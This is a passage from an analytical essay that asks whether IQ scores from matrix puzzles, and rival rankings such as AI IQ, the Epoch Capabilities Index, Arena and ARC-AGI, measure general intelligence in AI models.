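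Their argument starts with how psychologists build a test. Psychologists define the trait they want to measure, write questions that should reflect it, and try the questions on a sample of the people the test is for. They check which answers go together and revise the questions that do not fit. They can then use the scores to make predictions, but only about people like those in the sample. The SAT, for instance, suits older teenagers but not young children.

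No human test included language models in its sample, so the questions may not reflect the same trait in models as in people. Sühr and colleagues add that models may not have the trait at all, because psychologists developed their ideas of intelligence and personality by studying people, who have bodies and social lives.

Psychologists can check whether a test works the same way in two groups, a property called measurement invariance. Applied to a matrix puzzle, it requires that:

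> chance of a correct answer for a person of a given ability = chance of a correct answer for a model of the same ability

Suppose half of all people at a certain level of ability fail a puzzle with overlapping lines, but only a tenth of the models at that level do. The puzzle is unfairly easy for models, and a test with many such puzzles would make them look better than people who reason equally well. A test with many puzzles that are unfairly hard for models would make them look worse. Researchers can't detect either problem from the total score, so they need the results for each puzzle.

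Haznitrama and colleagues found signs that many models would fail such a check. They used matrix puzzles, a memory test and a card-sorting test, in ten versions overall. People largely agreed on which versions were harder, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two people. Of the ten models tested, only Gemini 3 Pro (0.79) and GPT-5 (0.72) matched people about this well. For the other eight, the correlation was near zero or negative, so the versions people found harder tended to be no harder for these models, or even easier. Newer models may be more like people in this respect, since the two exceptions were among the most advanced models tested.

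Sühr and colleagues give an example from a personality questionnaire. Responses to the statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" should reflect open-mindedness. Among 470 people, open-mindedness explained about 36% of the differences in responses. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times and treated each run as a separate person, open-mindedness explained only about 6%.

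The example explains the method well but is weak evidence about IQ tests. The differences between runs came from randomness in the answers of one model, GPT-4, which gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 statements. A matrix puzzle, unlike a personality question, has a correct answer, so a model that solves one has succeeded at a real task, whatever trait that reflects.

Sühr and colleagues also object to circular evidence. Developers often argue that a new benchmark measures intelligence because its scores agree with those of older benchmarks. But the older scores may mostly reflect how much computation went into training a model, in which case the new ones do too. To support a claim about intelligence in the human sense, Sühr and colleagues want the score to predict what intelligence predicts in people.

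They also point to practical harm. Language models have done well on the American bar exam for lawyers, and the publicity may have led people to trust them too much. A judge in Wyoming penalised three lawyers for citing court cases that an AI had made up. Tests designed for people can miss the weaknesses that matter most in a model. The bar exam, for example, does not check whether candidates invent cases, presumably because human candidates rarely do.

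Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop tests specifically for AI, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether a model should count as one individual or as a population, and what a representative sample of models would be when thousands of them derive from a few originals. But researchers can do experiments with models that are impossible with people, such as asking a model the same question again with the answers in a different order and no memory of the first attempt.

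The argument is much stronger against some uses of an IQ score than others. "This model solved more of these puzzles than 99% of people would" is a claim about one task, so it requires good human norms and similar test conditions, but not a general factor of intelligence. "This model is more intelligent than 99% of people" also assumes that puzzle scores correlate with other abilities. Researchers can check that assumption for AI models by testing many models on many tasks.

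### Do abilities go together in AI models?

Ilić and Gignac first posted the best-known study of this kind in 2023, and the final version uses results from March 2024. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and kept 591 after removing near-copies. The 12 tests covered school mathematics, common sense, reading, and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine.

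Models that did well on one test usually did well on the others, more consistently than people do. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the differences between models.

Part of the reason is that the tests were long, with a median of 300 questions, and models do not get tired. Longer tests are less affected by luck, which makes the correlations between them stronger. For the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a full human IQ test, because all 12 used text.

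None of the 12 tests was a matrix test, which limits how far the study's results apply to TrackingAI's scores. Three tests were supposed to measure fluid reasoning, the ability that matrix puzzles measure in people, but Ilić and Gignac call them acceptable at best. Two of the three consisted of mathematics problems. In the third, HellaSwag, the model chooses which of four sentences best continues a description of an everyday scene. HellaSwag scores correlated at 0.95 with scores on a reading test, but at only 0.45 with scores on one of the mathematics tests. So although the study found the general factor, the models' abilities did not divide up the way theories of human intelligence predict.

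Ilić and Gignac also concluded that it was unclear whether the factor reflected "true artificial general intelligence or merely artificial general achievement". Achievement is what someone has learned, while intelligence includes coping with new problems. A model trained on more text could do better on all 12 tests without being any better at unfamiliar problems.

Three studies from 2026 found the same pattern in other samples. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed the results of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, 19 of which had results on all five main benchmarks.

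| Sample | Number of tests | Differences explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| People | varies | 40–50% |
| 591 models (Ilić and Gignac) | 12 | 66% |
| 156 models (Haznitrama and colleagues) | 10 | 75% |
| 19 models (Krakauer) | 5 | 90% |

The largest study, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), is an Oxford master's thesis that covers 4,395 models and 19 language and reasoning tasks. The average correlation was 0.64, and one factor again dominated. This factor was stronger in models with more parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Kearns concluded that the general factor is "best explained as a proxy for model scale".

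If psychologists tested everyone from toddlers to adults together, nearly all abilities would correlate strongly, simply because they all improve with age. To avoid this, IQ tests compare people with others of the same age. The studies of AI models, however, mix small models with models hundreds of times larger, and old ones with new ones.

Model size does not seem to explain everything, though. When Kearns removed its effect, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, about the same as for people. Kearns also reported that the dominant factor split into two of similar size when the analysis accounted for the number of parameters. But the same split appeared without that adjustment once Kearns had converted the percentage scores to a different scale, so it is poor evidence that the general factor only reflected model size.

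Krakauer removed the general improvement over time, so that each model's score showed how good it was for its release date. One factor still explained 77% of the differences, so release dates do not explain everything either.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as models have become more specialised. Up to March 2024, one factor explained 92% of the differences in models' scores on four benchmarks. For models released after September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, it explained 64%. But the 64% comes from only four models, and four models with unrelated scores would typically give about 60%, so the apparent decline could easily be due to chance.

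A second argument for specialisation, that models gain one ability at the expense of another, has a similar weakness. When Krakauer removed the general factor from five benchmarks, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing the general factor here is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score, so a model that is above its own average on some tests has to be below it on others. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

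A general factor among language models therefore seems real, though its cause is uncertain. It describes differences within a group but doesn't measure the group's overall level, so even a set of very weak models could have a strong general factor. It also helps little in comparing the April 2026 leaders, which were all large, recent models from rich companies, because a factor that separates small models from large ones may not separate a model that scored 145 from one that scored 141.

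### Do matrix scores go along with the rest?

None of these general factors included matrix puzzles, but Haznitrama and colleagues also compared ten models' scores on image-based matrix puzzles with the models' averages on 11 standard benchmarks. The correlation was 0.09, so a model's puzzle score barely predicted its benchmark average. When they combined the puzzles with the memory and card-sorting tests, the correlation rose to 0.86.

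Taken at face value, the first result is evidence against treating a puzzle score as a measure of an AI's general intelligence. But ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, because the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, a range that includes the typical human figure. The result also covers only puzzles shown as images, which many of the ten models read badly, and could be different for puzzles in text form.

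The image puzzles did correlate strongly, at 0.87, with ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the coloured-grid puzzles that o3 became known for solving. Only six models had scores on both tests, so the true correlation could be as low as 0.2. Still, the two results together fit the idea that matrix puzzles measure a real but narrow ability in AI models, one that helps with other abstract visual puzzles but perhaps not much else.

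### A full set of IQ tests

A standard IQ test for people combines results for several abilities into one score. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) at Google and the University of Washington tried to test AI the same way. They adapted 11 parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS) and gave them to six models from 2024. Trained psychologists marked the answers by the rules for people. The researchers left out the parts that require drawing or handling objects, so they could not measure processing speed or calculate an official overall IQ.

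The table gives the models' scores on the IQ scale. The last column is a simple average of the other three, to show what a single figure would look like.

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 | 112 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 | 116 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 | 101 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 | 112 |
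| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 | 113 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 | 124 |

GPT-4o's average score of 116 does not describe any of its abilities. Its working memory score was 92 points higher than its perceptual reasoning score. If the two abilities correlate at 0.5 in people, about one person in a billion would have a gap that large. A single number is a fair summary of a person's abilities because their separate scores are usually close together. GPT-4o's scores are so far apart that its average depends mostly on which tests are included.

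A test with only one kind of task makes this problem worse, because the score can depend heavily on which task is chosen. GPT-4o got the top mark for general knowledge, equal to an IQ of 145, and nearly the lowest for matrix reasoning, equal to 55. TrackingAI's figure of 63 for GPT-4o on matrix images therefore didn't show how well it could answer questions.

The choice of tests can also change the order of the models. Before rounding, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about seven points ahead of GPT-4o on the simple average. Without perceptual reasoning, GPT-4o would have been ahead by half a point.

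AI models can have uneven abilities and still show a general factor, meaning that models that are better at one task tend to be better at others. For example, all language models could be weak at images while the better ones at text were also better at images. The gaps between a model's own abilities make comparison with people misleading, because readers assume that someone with an IQ of 145 has no ability at the level of an IQ of 50.

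### Has the profile become more even?

The models in the WAIS experiment were about two years old by April 2026. To test newer models, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote the AIQ Benchmark, a set of nine tests with 428 new questions. In some areas, the questions go far beyond human limits. For example, the WAIS asks people to remember up to nine digits, while the longest sequence in the new tests has 1,600. The researchers tested six Gemini models and six OpenAI models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

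The results are percentages of correct answers, because no sample of people has taken the tests. Three Gemini models show how the profile changed. The working memory figures are averages of four tests.

| Test | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| Working memory | 54% | 97% | 100% |
| Algebra described in words | 46% | 90% | 97% |
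| Algebra shown in pictures | 31% | 69% | 97% |
| Pattern completion | 29% | 62% | 80% |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53% | 63% | 80% |

The two algebra tests best compare performance on words and images because both use the same kind of problem. One describes a set of balanced scales in words and the other shows them in images, and the model has to work out which shapes would balance another scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21 percentage points higher with words, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well with both.

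Galatzer-Levy and colleagues nevertheless concluded that models have a built-in bias towards language, which more data and computation may not overcome. Their latest results do not support such a strong conclusion. The gap in algebra had closed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found the missing part of a picture more often than any earlier Gemini model. Its two lowest scores were still on visual tests, but the profile was much less uneven than in 2024.

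Pattern completion is the closest of the nine tests to the Mensa Norway puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36 of the 45 questions, while its TrackingAI score of 141 implies about 32 out of 35. Puzzle-solving was one of its weaker abilities on the new tests, even though it ranked near the top in April for solving puzzles. The older and cheaper Gemini 3.0 Flash solved 38 but did worse on the nine tests as a whole. The two-question difference may be luck, but it shows how a ranking by puzzles alone can put the weaker model first.

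Haznitrama and colleagues found another weakness in recent models. In their memory test, a token is hidden in one of several boxes, and the player opens one box at a time to find it. The token then moves to a box that has not held it before, and the search starts again. Players lose points for opening boxes that they should know are empty. People mostly lost points by forgetting which boxes they had opened, and they scored 0.98 out of 1 when they could see a full record of their earlier moves. Models always had such a record but failed to use it well. Gemini 3 Pro averaged only 0.79 on the harder image version, and its score varied widely between runs. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the images.

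### A more modest use of the score

The strongest defence of TrackingAI's scores is that an IQ-style score can be a readable measure of progress on one kind of task. This is a much weaker claim than the one in the headlines. Lott himself describes the scores in a similar way, as results on selected questions that guarantee nothing about other tasks.

Even Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models and tracking progress. They cite the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who argues that rankings are often more reliable than the scores behind them. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests with new pictures, the models' scores changed but their order stayed much the same. But Sühr and colleagues add that rankings are stable only among models with the same training data. The companies in the April ranking each use their own training data, so the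 order of their models could change more between sets of puzzles.

The modest claim holds only if the puzzles and procedure stay the same, the models have not memorised the answers, and the test is hard enough to leave room for improvement. The public test was still hard enough in April 2026, but not by September, when two models had full marks. Comparing the text versions with people would also require norms from people who had worked from the same descriptions.

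To claim that the scores measure general intelligence, researchers would need evidence that models with higher puzzle scores also do better at unrelated work. With about 30 models, they would have a good chance of detecting a correlation as strong as the typical one in people. TrackingAI already tests more than 30 a week, and many of them have published results on other benchmarks. The comparison would be most useful among models of similar size and age. However, several versions of the same model should not count as independent cases, so TrackingAI's full list may still be too short.

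The IQ scale is easy to read because people already know what to expect of a person with an IQ of 145, but those expectations make it misleading for a model. TrackingAI could avoid this problem by publishing the number of correct answers next to the IQ, so that readers could make the same comparison without assuming anything about the models' other abilities. On its scale, an average person would get about 18 of the 35 puzzles right, and the two leaders in April got about 33.

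## Do other tests rank the same models in the same order?

Several other rankings in the spring of 2026 also put models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic near the top, but in varying orders. Grok 4.20 did less well in some of them than in TrackingAI's.

The tests do not always use the same version of each model. The results below for Grok 4.20 come from its standard or developer versions, not from the Expert Mode that scored 145. Some rankings include GPT-5.4 Pro, and others include only the standard GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is the easiest to compare across tests, because nearly all of them used the same version.

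### AI IQ

Ryan Shea's site AI IQ, which converts benchmark results into IQs, covers much more than puzzles. Shea sorts 12 benchmarks into four groups:

| Group | Benchmarks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 | Coloured-grid puzzles |
| Mathematical | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, FrontierMath Tier 4, AIME, ProofBench | Competition and research-level problems |
| Programming | Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Verified, SciCode | Software and scientific code |
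| Academic | Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, GPQA Diamond | Expert-level questions, mostly in science |

For each benchmark, a curve that Shea sets by hand turns the model's result into an IQ. The overall IQ is a plain average of the four groups:

> IQ = (abstract + mathematical + programming + academic) ÷ 4

The curves can decide which of two similar models ranks higher. Suppose one model's lead on abstract puzzles is worth 8 IQ points on Shea's curve, and the other's lead in programming is worth 6. The first model wins by half a point overall. If a steeper programming curve made the same lead worth 10 points, the second model would win by half a point, even though neither model's answers had changed.

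By mid-May 2026, AI IQ had GPT-5.5 at about 136, Claude Opus 4.7 at 132, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 131, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 129, according to VentureBeat. When AI IQ launched, the South Korean news site Digital Today listed the order as GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 soon moved from fourth to second, but a small change in score can reorder models that are only a point apart.

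Neither report includes a figure for GPT-5.4 Pro or Grok 4.20. Digital Today mentions the newer Grok 4.3, but Grok 4.3's results are a poor substitute for Grok 4.20's because Epoch AI rated a beta version of Grok 4.3 about five points lower on Epoch's own index.

Critics on social media accused AI IQ of a "complete lack of transparency" about how Shea made and checked the curves. The site does list its benchmarks and show the shape of each curve, but VentureBeat found that it had not published the raw data or exact formulas. Without them, outsiders cannot recalculate the scores or test how much the order depends on the curves.

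Shea limits how much a score can rise from easier benchmarks and from those that models may have seen in training. Models also need results in at least two of the four groups. Missing results lower the score so that, according to the site, "missing coverage cannot make a model look better by omission". This penalty puts expensive modes that few people have tested at a disadvantage.

These precautions are reasonable, but the result still isn't a human IQ, because the curves reflect Shea's judgement rather than the scores of a norm sample. The curves put GPT-4 Turbo at about 75 in October 2023, while a version of the same model averaged 112 on the three Wechsler scores from Galatzer-Levy and colleagues. AI IQ's figures are more useful for comparing models with each other, although a difference of one or two points is too small to rely on.

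### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks, but it calculates their difficulty from the results instead of setting it by hand. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a statistical method that comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who took different exams. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

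> expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score rises with capability. Epoch AI estimates capability, difficulty and slope together by finding values that fit the known results. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about its capability.

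Epoch AI chose its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 130 and GPT-5 would score 150. The spring models' scores therefore resemble IQs, but they are not IQs. The choice of numbers was arbitrary, and Epoch AI calls the absolute values "meaningless by themselves".

| Model | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 | 155.4–165.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.3 | 153.5–163.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 | 153.7–163.8 |
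| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 152.3–163.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 152.5–163.0 |
| Muse Spark | 154.6 | 151.1–162.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 154.3 | 148.8–161.3 |

TrackingAI's joint leaders are at opposite ends of this table, but their indexes are close. On ARC-AGI, which has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, the formula predicts about 93% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 87% for Grok 4.20. Epoch AI reports that the highest index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, the gap between the two models' indexes equals roughly three months of progress.

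All the intervals overlap, so the order is uncertain. But part of the uncertainty is about how far the scale stretches above GPT-5, which affects all seven models in much the same way, so the order is less uncertain than the overlap makes it look. Grok 4.20 has the widest interval, and Epoch AI cannot rule out that Grok 4.20 was as capable as GPT-5.4 Pro.

Grok did less well on another set of tests. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, ran its full set of benchmarks on a developer version of Grok in March. Vals AI's *Grok 4.20 (Reasoning)* (2026) reports an improvement over xAI's earlier models, but ranks Grok from 34th of 138 on one benchmark to 103rd of 109 on another. The rankings probably include models released later, which would push Grok down, but its rank still depended heavily on the task.

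### Arena ratings

People's preferences give yet another order. On the Arena website, users compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a rating like those in chess, where beating a strong opponent counts for more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, lists the best rating of each company in March 2026:

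| Company | Arena rating | Points behind first place |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | 0 |
| xAI | 1,495 | 8 |
| Google | 1,494 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 22 |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 54 |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 79 |

Anthropic's entry was Claude Opus 4.6. The report does not name the xAI, Google and OpenAI models behind the other ratings, so the OpenAI model in fourth place may not be a version of GPT-5.4, which came out that month.

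The 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is small. Under the formula used in chess, the higher-rated model would win about 53% of the votes. The one-point gap between xAI and Google is negligible.

Stanford HAI also cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues that questioned whether the ratings were fair. Companies could test several variants of a model privately and publish only the one that rated best, so its rating could reflect luck as well as quality. Training on more Arena data also improved results on tests derived from Arena, so a high rating may partly reflect training to suit Arena's voters. Even fair ratings would measure something different from TrackingAI's test, because a clear, friendly answer can win votes without difficult reasoning. Shea uses Arena ratings only for an "emotional intelligence" score, which is separate from his IQ scores.

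### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The tests most similar to matrix puzzles are ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which use coloured-grid puzzles. Unlike the Mensa Norway test, they have no answer options, so guessing is almost useless. People need about 30 seconds for a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes for one from ARC-AGI-2.

There's An AI For That, a directory of AI tools, lists these ARC-AGI-2 scores for the spring models:

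| Model | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2% |
| Muse Spark | 42.5% |

On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.4 Pro was ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, as it was on TrackingAI. Muse Spark was close behind them on TrackingAI's Mensa Norway test but solved only about half as many of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as GPT-5.4 Pro.

The average test-taker solved 60% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). GPT-5.4 Pro did better than that and Muse Spark did worse, although a TrackingAI score close to 141 would put Muse Spark above more than 99% of people.

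Grok 4.20, which tied for first on TrackingAI, is missing from the ARC-AGI-2 list, but its successor's score suggests that it would not have been near the top. Grok 4.5 scored 52.6% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Expert Mode might have scored higher than a standard version, since Pro mode added ten percentage points to GPT-5.4's score, but a gain of that size would still have left Grok 4.5 well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. This comparison assumes that Grok did not get worse at these puzzles between April and July.

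High scores on ARC-AGI-2 may also come from practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs these tests, argues that leading models had probably trained on a very large number of similar puzzles. A company can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them and check the answers, and then train the model on the reasoning that worked. As evidence, the paper quotes the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model was given grids of numbers with no mention of colours or ARC-AGI, yet it called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. The model clearly knew the format, but the quotation does not show how much this raised its score.

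### What does an interactive test add?

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, a few weeks before TrackingAI's scores of 145. It is a set of small games without instructions, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, and sees what changes.

Someone solving a matrix puzzle knows the goal from the start and has all the information on the page. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player has to decide what to try to get information. A player might move a block onto a coloured square, see a door open, and guess that the goal is to get through it. If the guess is wrong, the player has to revise it and remember what the attempt revealed. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so the player also has to plan several moves ahead.

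Guessing is also much less effective on ARC Prize's test than on a multiple-choice test. A random guesser gets one in six Mensa Norway puzzles right. ARC Prize set a limit of one success per 10,000 random attempts at a level, although it allowed some of the introductory levels to be easier.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed all its levels. Every game in the test is therefore solvable by some people, but not necessarily by everyone. For many of the games, at least six people completed all the levels.

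The scores of the leading models at launch were all below 1%:

| Version tested | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Max) | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 (High) | 0.20% |
| Grok-4.20 (Beta 0309 Reasoning) | 0.10% |

The list does not include GPT-5.4 Pro or Grok's Expert Mode. The scores are also not simply the share of games won, because they depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people:

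> score for a level = (actions a person needs ÷ actions the model needs)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as a person therefore gets 25% for that level. Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game is worth only a fifteenth of the game's score. A model that completed only the first level of every game, and took three times as many actions as a person, would score 0.7% overall.

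The order of the four models was almost meaningless. The test set had 55 games, so completing one first level as efficiently as a person added 0.12 percentage points to a model's score. Grok scored slightly less than one such level would earn, and Claude scored about as much as four. The scores do show, however, that models with excellent results on matrix puzzles made almost no progress in games that members of the public completed.

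### How much depends on the setup?

Some of the difficulty came from how the models took the test. Researchers at Duke University gave Claude Opus 4.6 a program that helped it use code to search its earlier moves. The model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% in one game but stayed at 0% in another. The program helped a great deal when its strategies suited the game, but it did not make the model a good player in general.

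Scores without such specialised help also rose quickly. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on the games and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. GPT-5.6 did slightly better on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with 92.5% against 90.4%, and also had TrackingAI's highest known offline score, 136.

Faisal (2026) noted in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by November, but only with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% with the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

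The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, the model keeps only what it writes down for later moves. The adapted setup preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup at its highest reasoning setting, but 96.7% with the adapted setup, even with reasoning switched off.

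A low score can therefore mean that a model lost track of what it had learned, rather than that it failed to work out the game. A model answers a matrix puzzle once and has nothing to carry over, so this weakness does not affect its score there.

News coverage dropped the version labels from TrackingAI's ranking, and it also confused the setups. Many outlets compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, although the first figure came from the adapted setup and the second from the standard one. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made the same comparison.

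The rapid rise means the failures of March 2026 did not reflect a lasting limit of AI. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But the April leaders were much earlier models, and GPT-6 Astra's success is not evidence that they had the same ability.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

All of these rankings reward a model for getting many tasks right, but a user may care more about whether it gets the same task right every time. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark for this called Humanity's First Exam, a play on the name of Humanity's Last Exam, which is known for its difficulty. The new test asks simple questions and checks whether a model answers them correctly when it tries again or when the wording changes slightly (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*).

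Small error rates add up when a model has to succeed repeatedly. The table assumes that a model makes five independent attempts at the same question:

| Chance of success on one attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 33% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 77% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 95% |

A test that requires five successes clearly separates a model that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 99% of the time, but the two would score nearly the same on a test that gives credit for one success.

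TrackingAI's average lies between these two measures, and models with the same average can differ greatly in reliability. A model that solved the same 33 of the 35 puzzles in every run would score 145. A model with a 94% chance of solving each puzzle in each run would also score 145, but it would solve only about 23 of the puzzles in all seven runs.

Lott could measure this from TrackingAI's existing runs by counting how many puzzles each model solved every time. That count would not show how models handle changes in wording, which Humanity's First Exam also tests. The exam came out seven months after the April ranking, too late to influence how people read the ranking.

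### Where do the rankings agree?

The rankings agree best about large differences. The table compares the public test with the Epoch Capabilities Index for models from different generations.

| Model | TrackingAI, public test | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 133.0 |
| o3 | 136 | 147.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 142 | 153.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 145 | 154.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 147 | 154.7 |
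| GPT-5.4 Pro | 150 | 157.9 |

Both measures rank these six models in the same order, although one uses only matrix puzzles and the other uses many kinds of tasks. Much of the agreement is explained by newer models tending to be better at almost everything. Grok's 145 looks less surprising in this comparison because it falls between the scores of two models with similar positions on the index.

The agreement does not hold among models released within a few months of each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks above GPT-5.2 Pro on the index but scored six points lower on TrackingAI. The vision version of GPT-5.4 Pro scored 145, also below GPT-5.2 Pro. Differences of that size amount to only about two puzzles.

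Three of the spring models have results on AI IQ, the index and both ARC-AGI tests:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI IQ | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (tied) | – | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| ARC-AGI-3 at launch | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |

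Each of the three comes first, or ties for first, on at least one measure and last on at least one other. The orders differ even though ARC-AGI results count towards both AI IQ and the index, which should make them more alike.

The Epoch Capabilities Index and ARC-AGI-2 support one part of TrackingAI's order, since both also put GPT-5.4 Pro ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro's extra computation probably helped, because the standard GPT-5.4 was behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on ARC-AGI-2.

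The evidence for Grok's share of first place is weaker. Grok 4.20 was behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on the index and on ARC-AGI-3, and xAI's one-point lead over Google on Arena is too small to be meaningful. But none of those results came from Expert Mode. If xAI or ARC Prize ran that mode on ARC-AGI-2, a score near GPT-5.4 Pro's 83.3% would suggest that longer reasoning had made Grok as good at puzzles as GPT-5.4 Pro, while a score near Grok 4.5's 52.6% would suggest that Grok 4.20's 145 depended on something particular to the Mensa Norway test.
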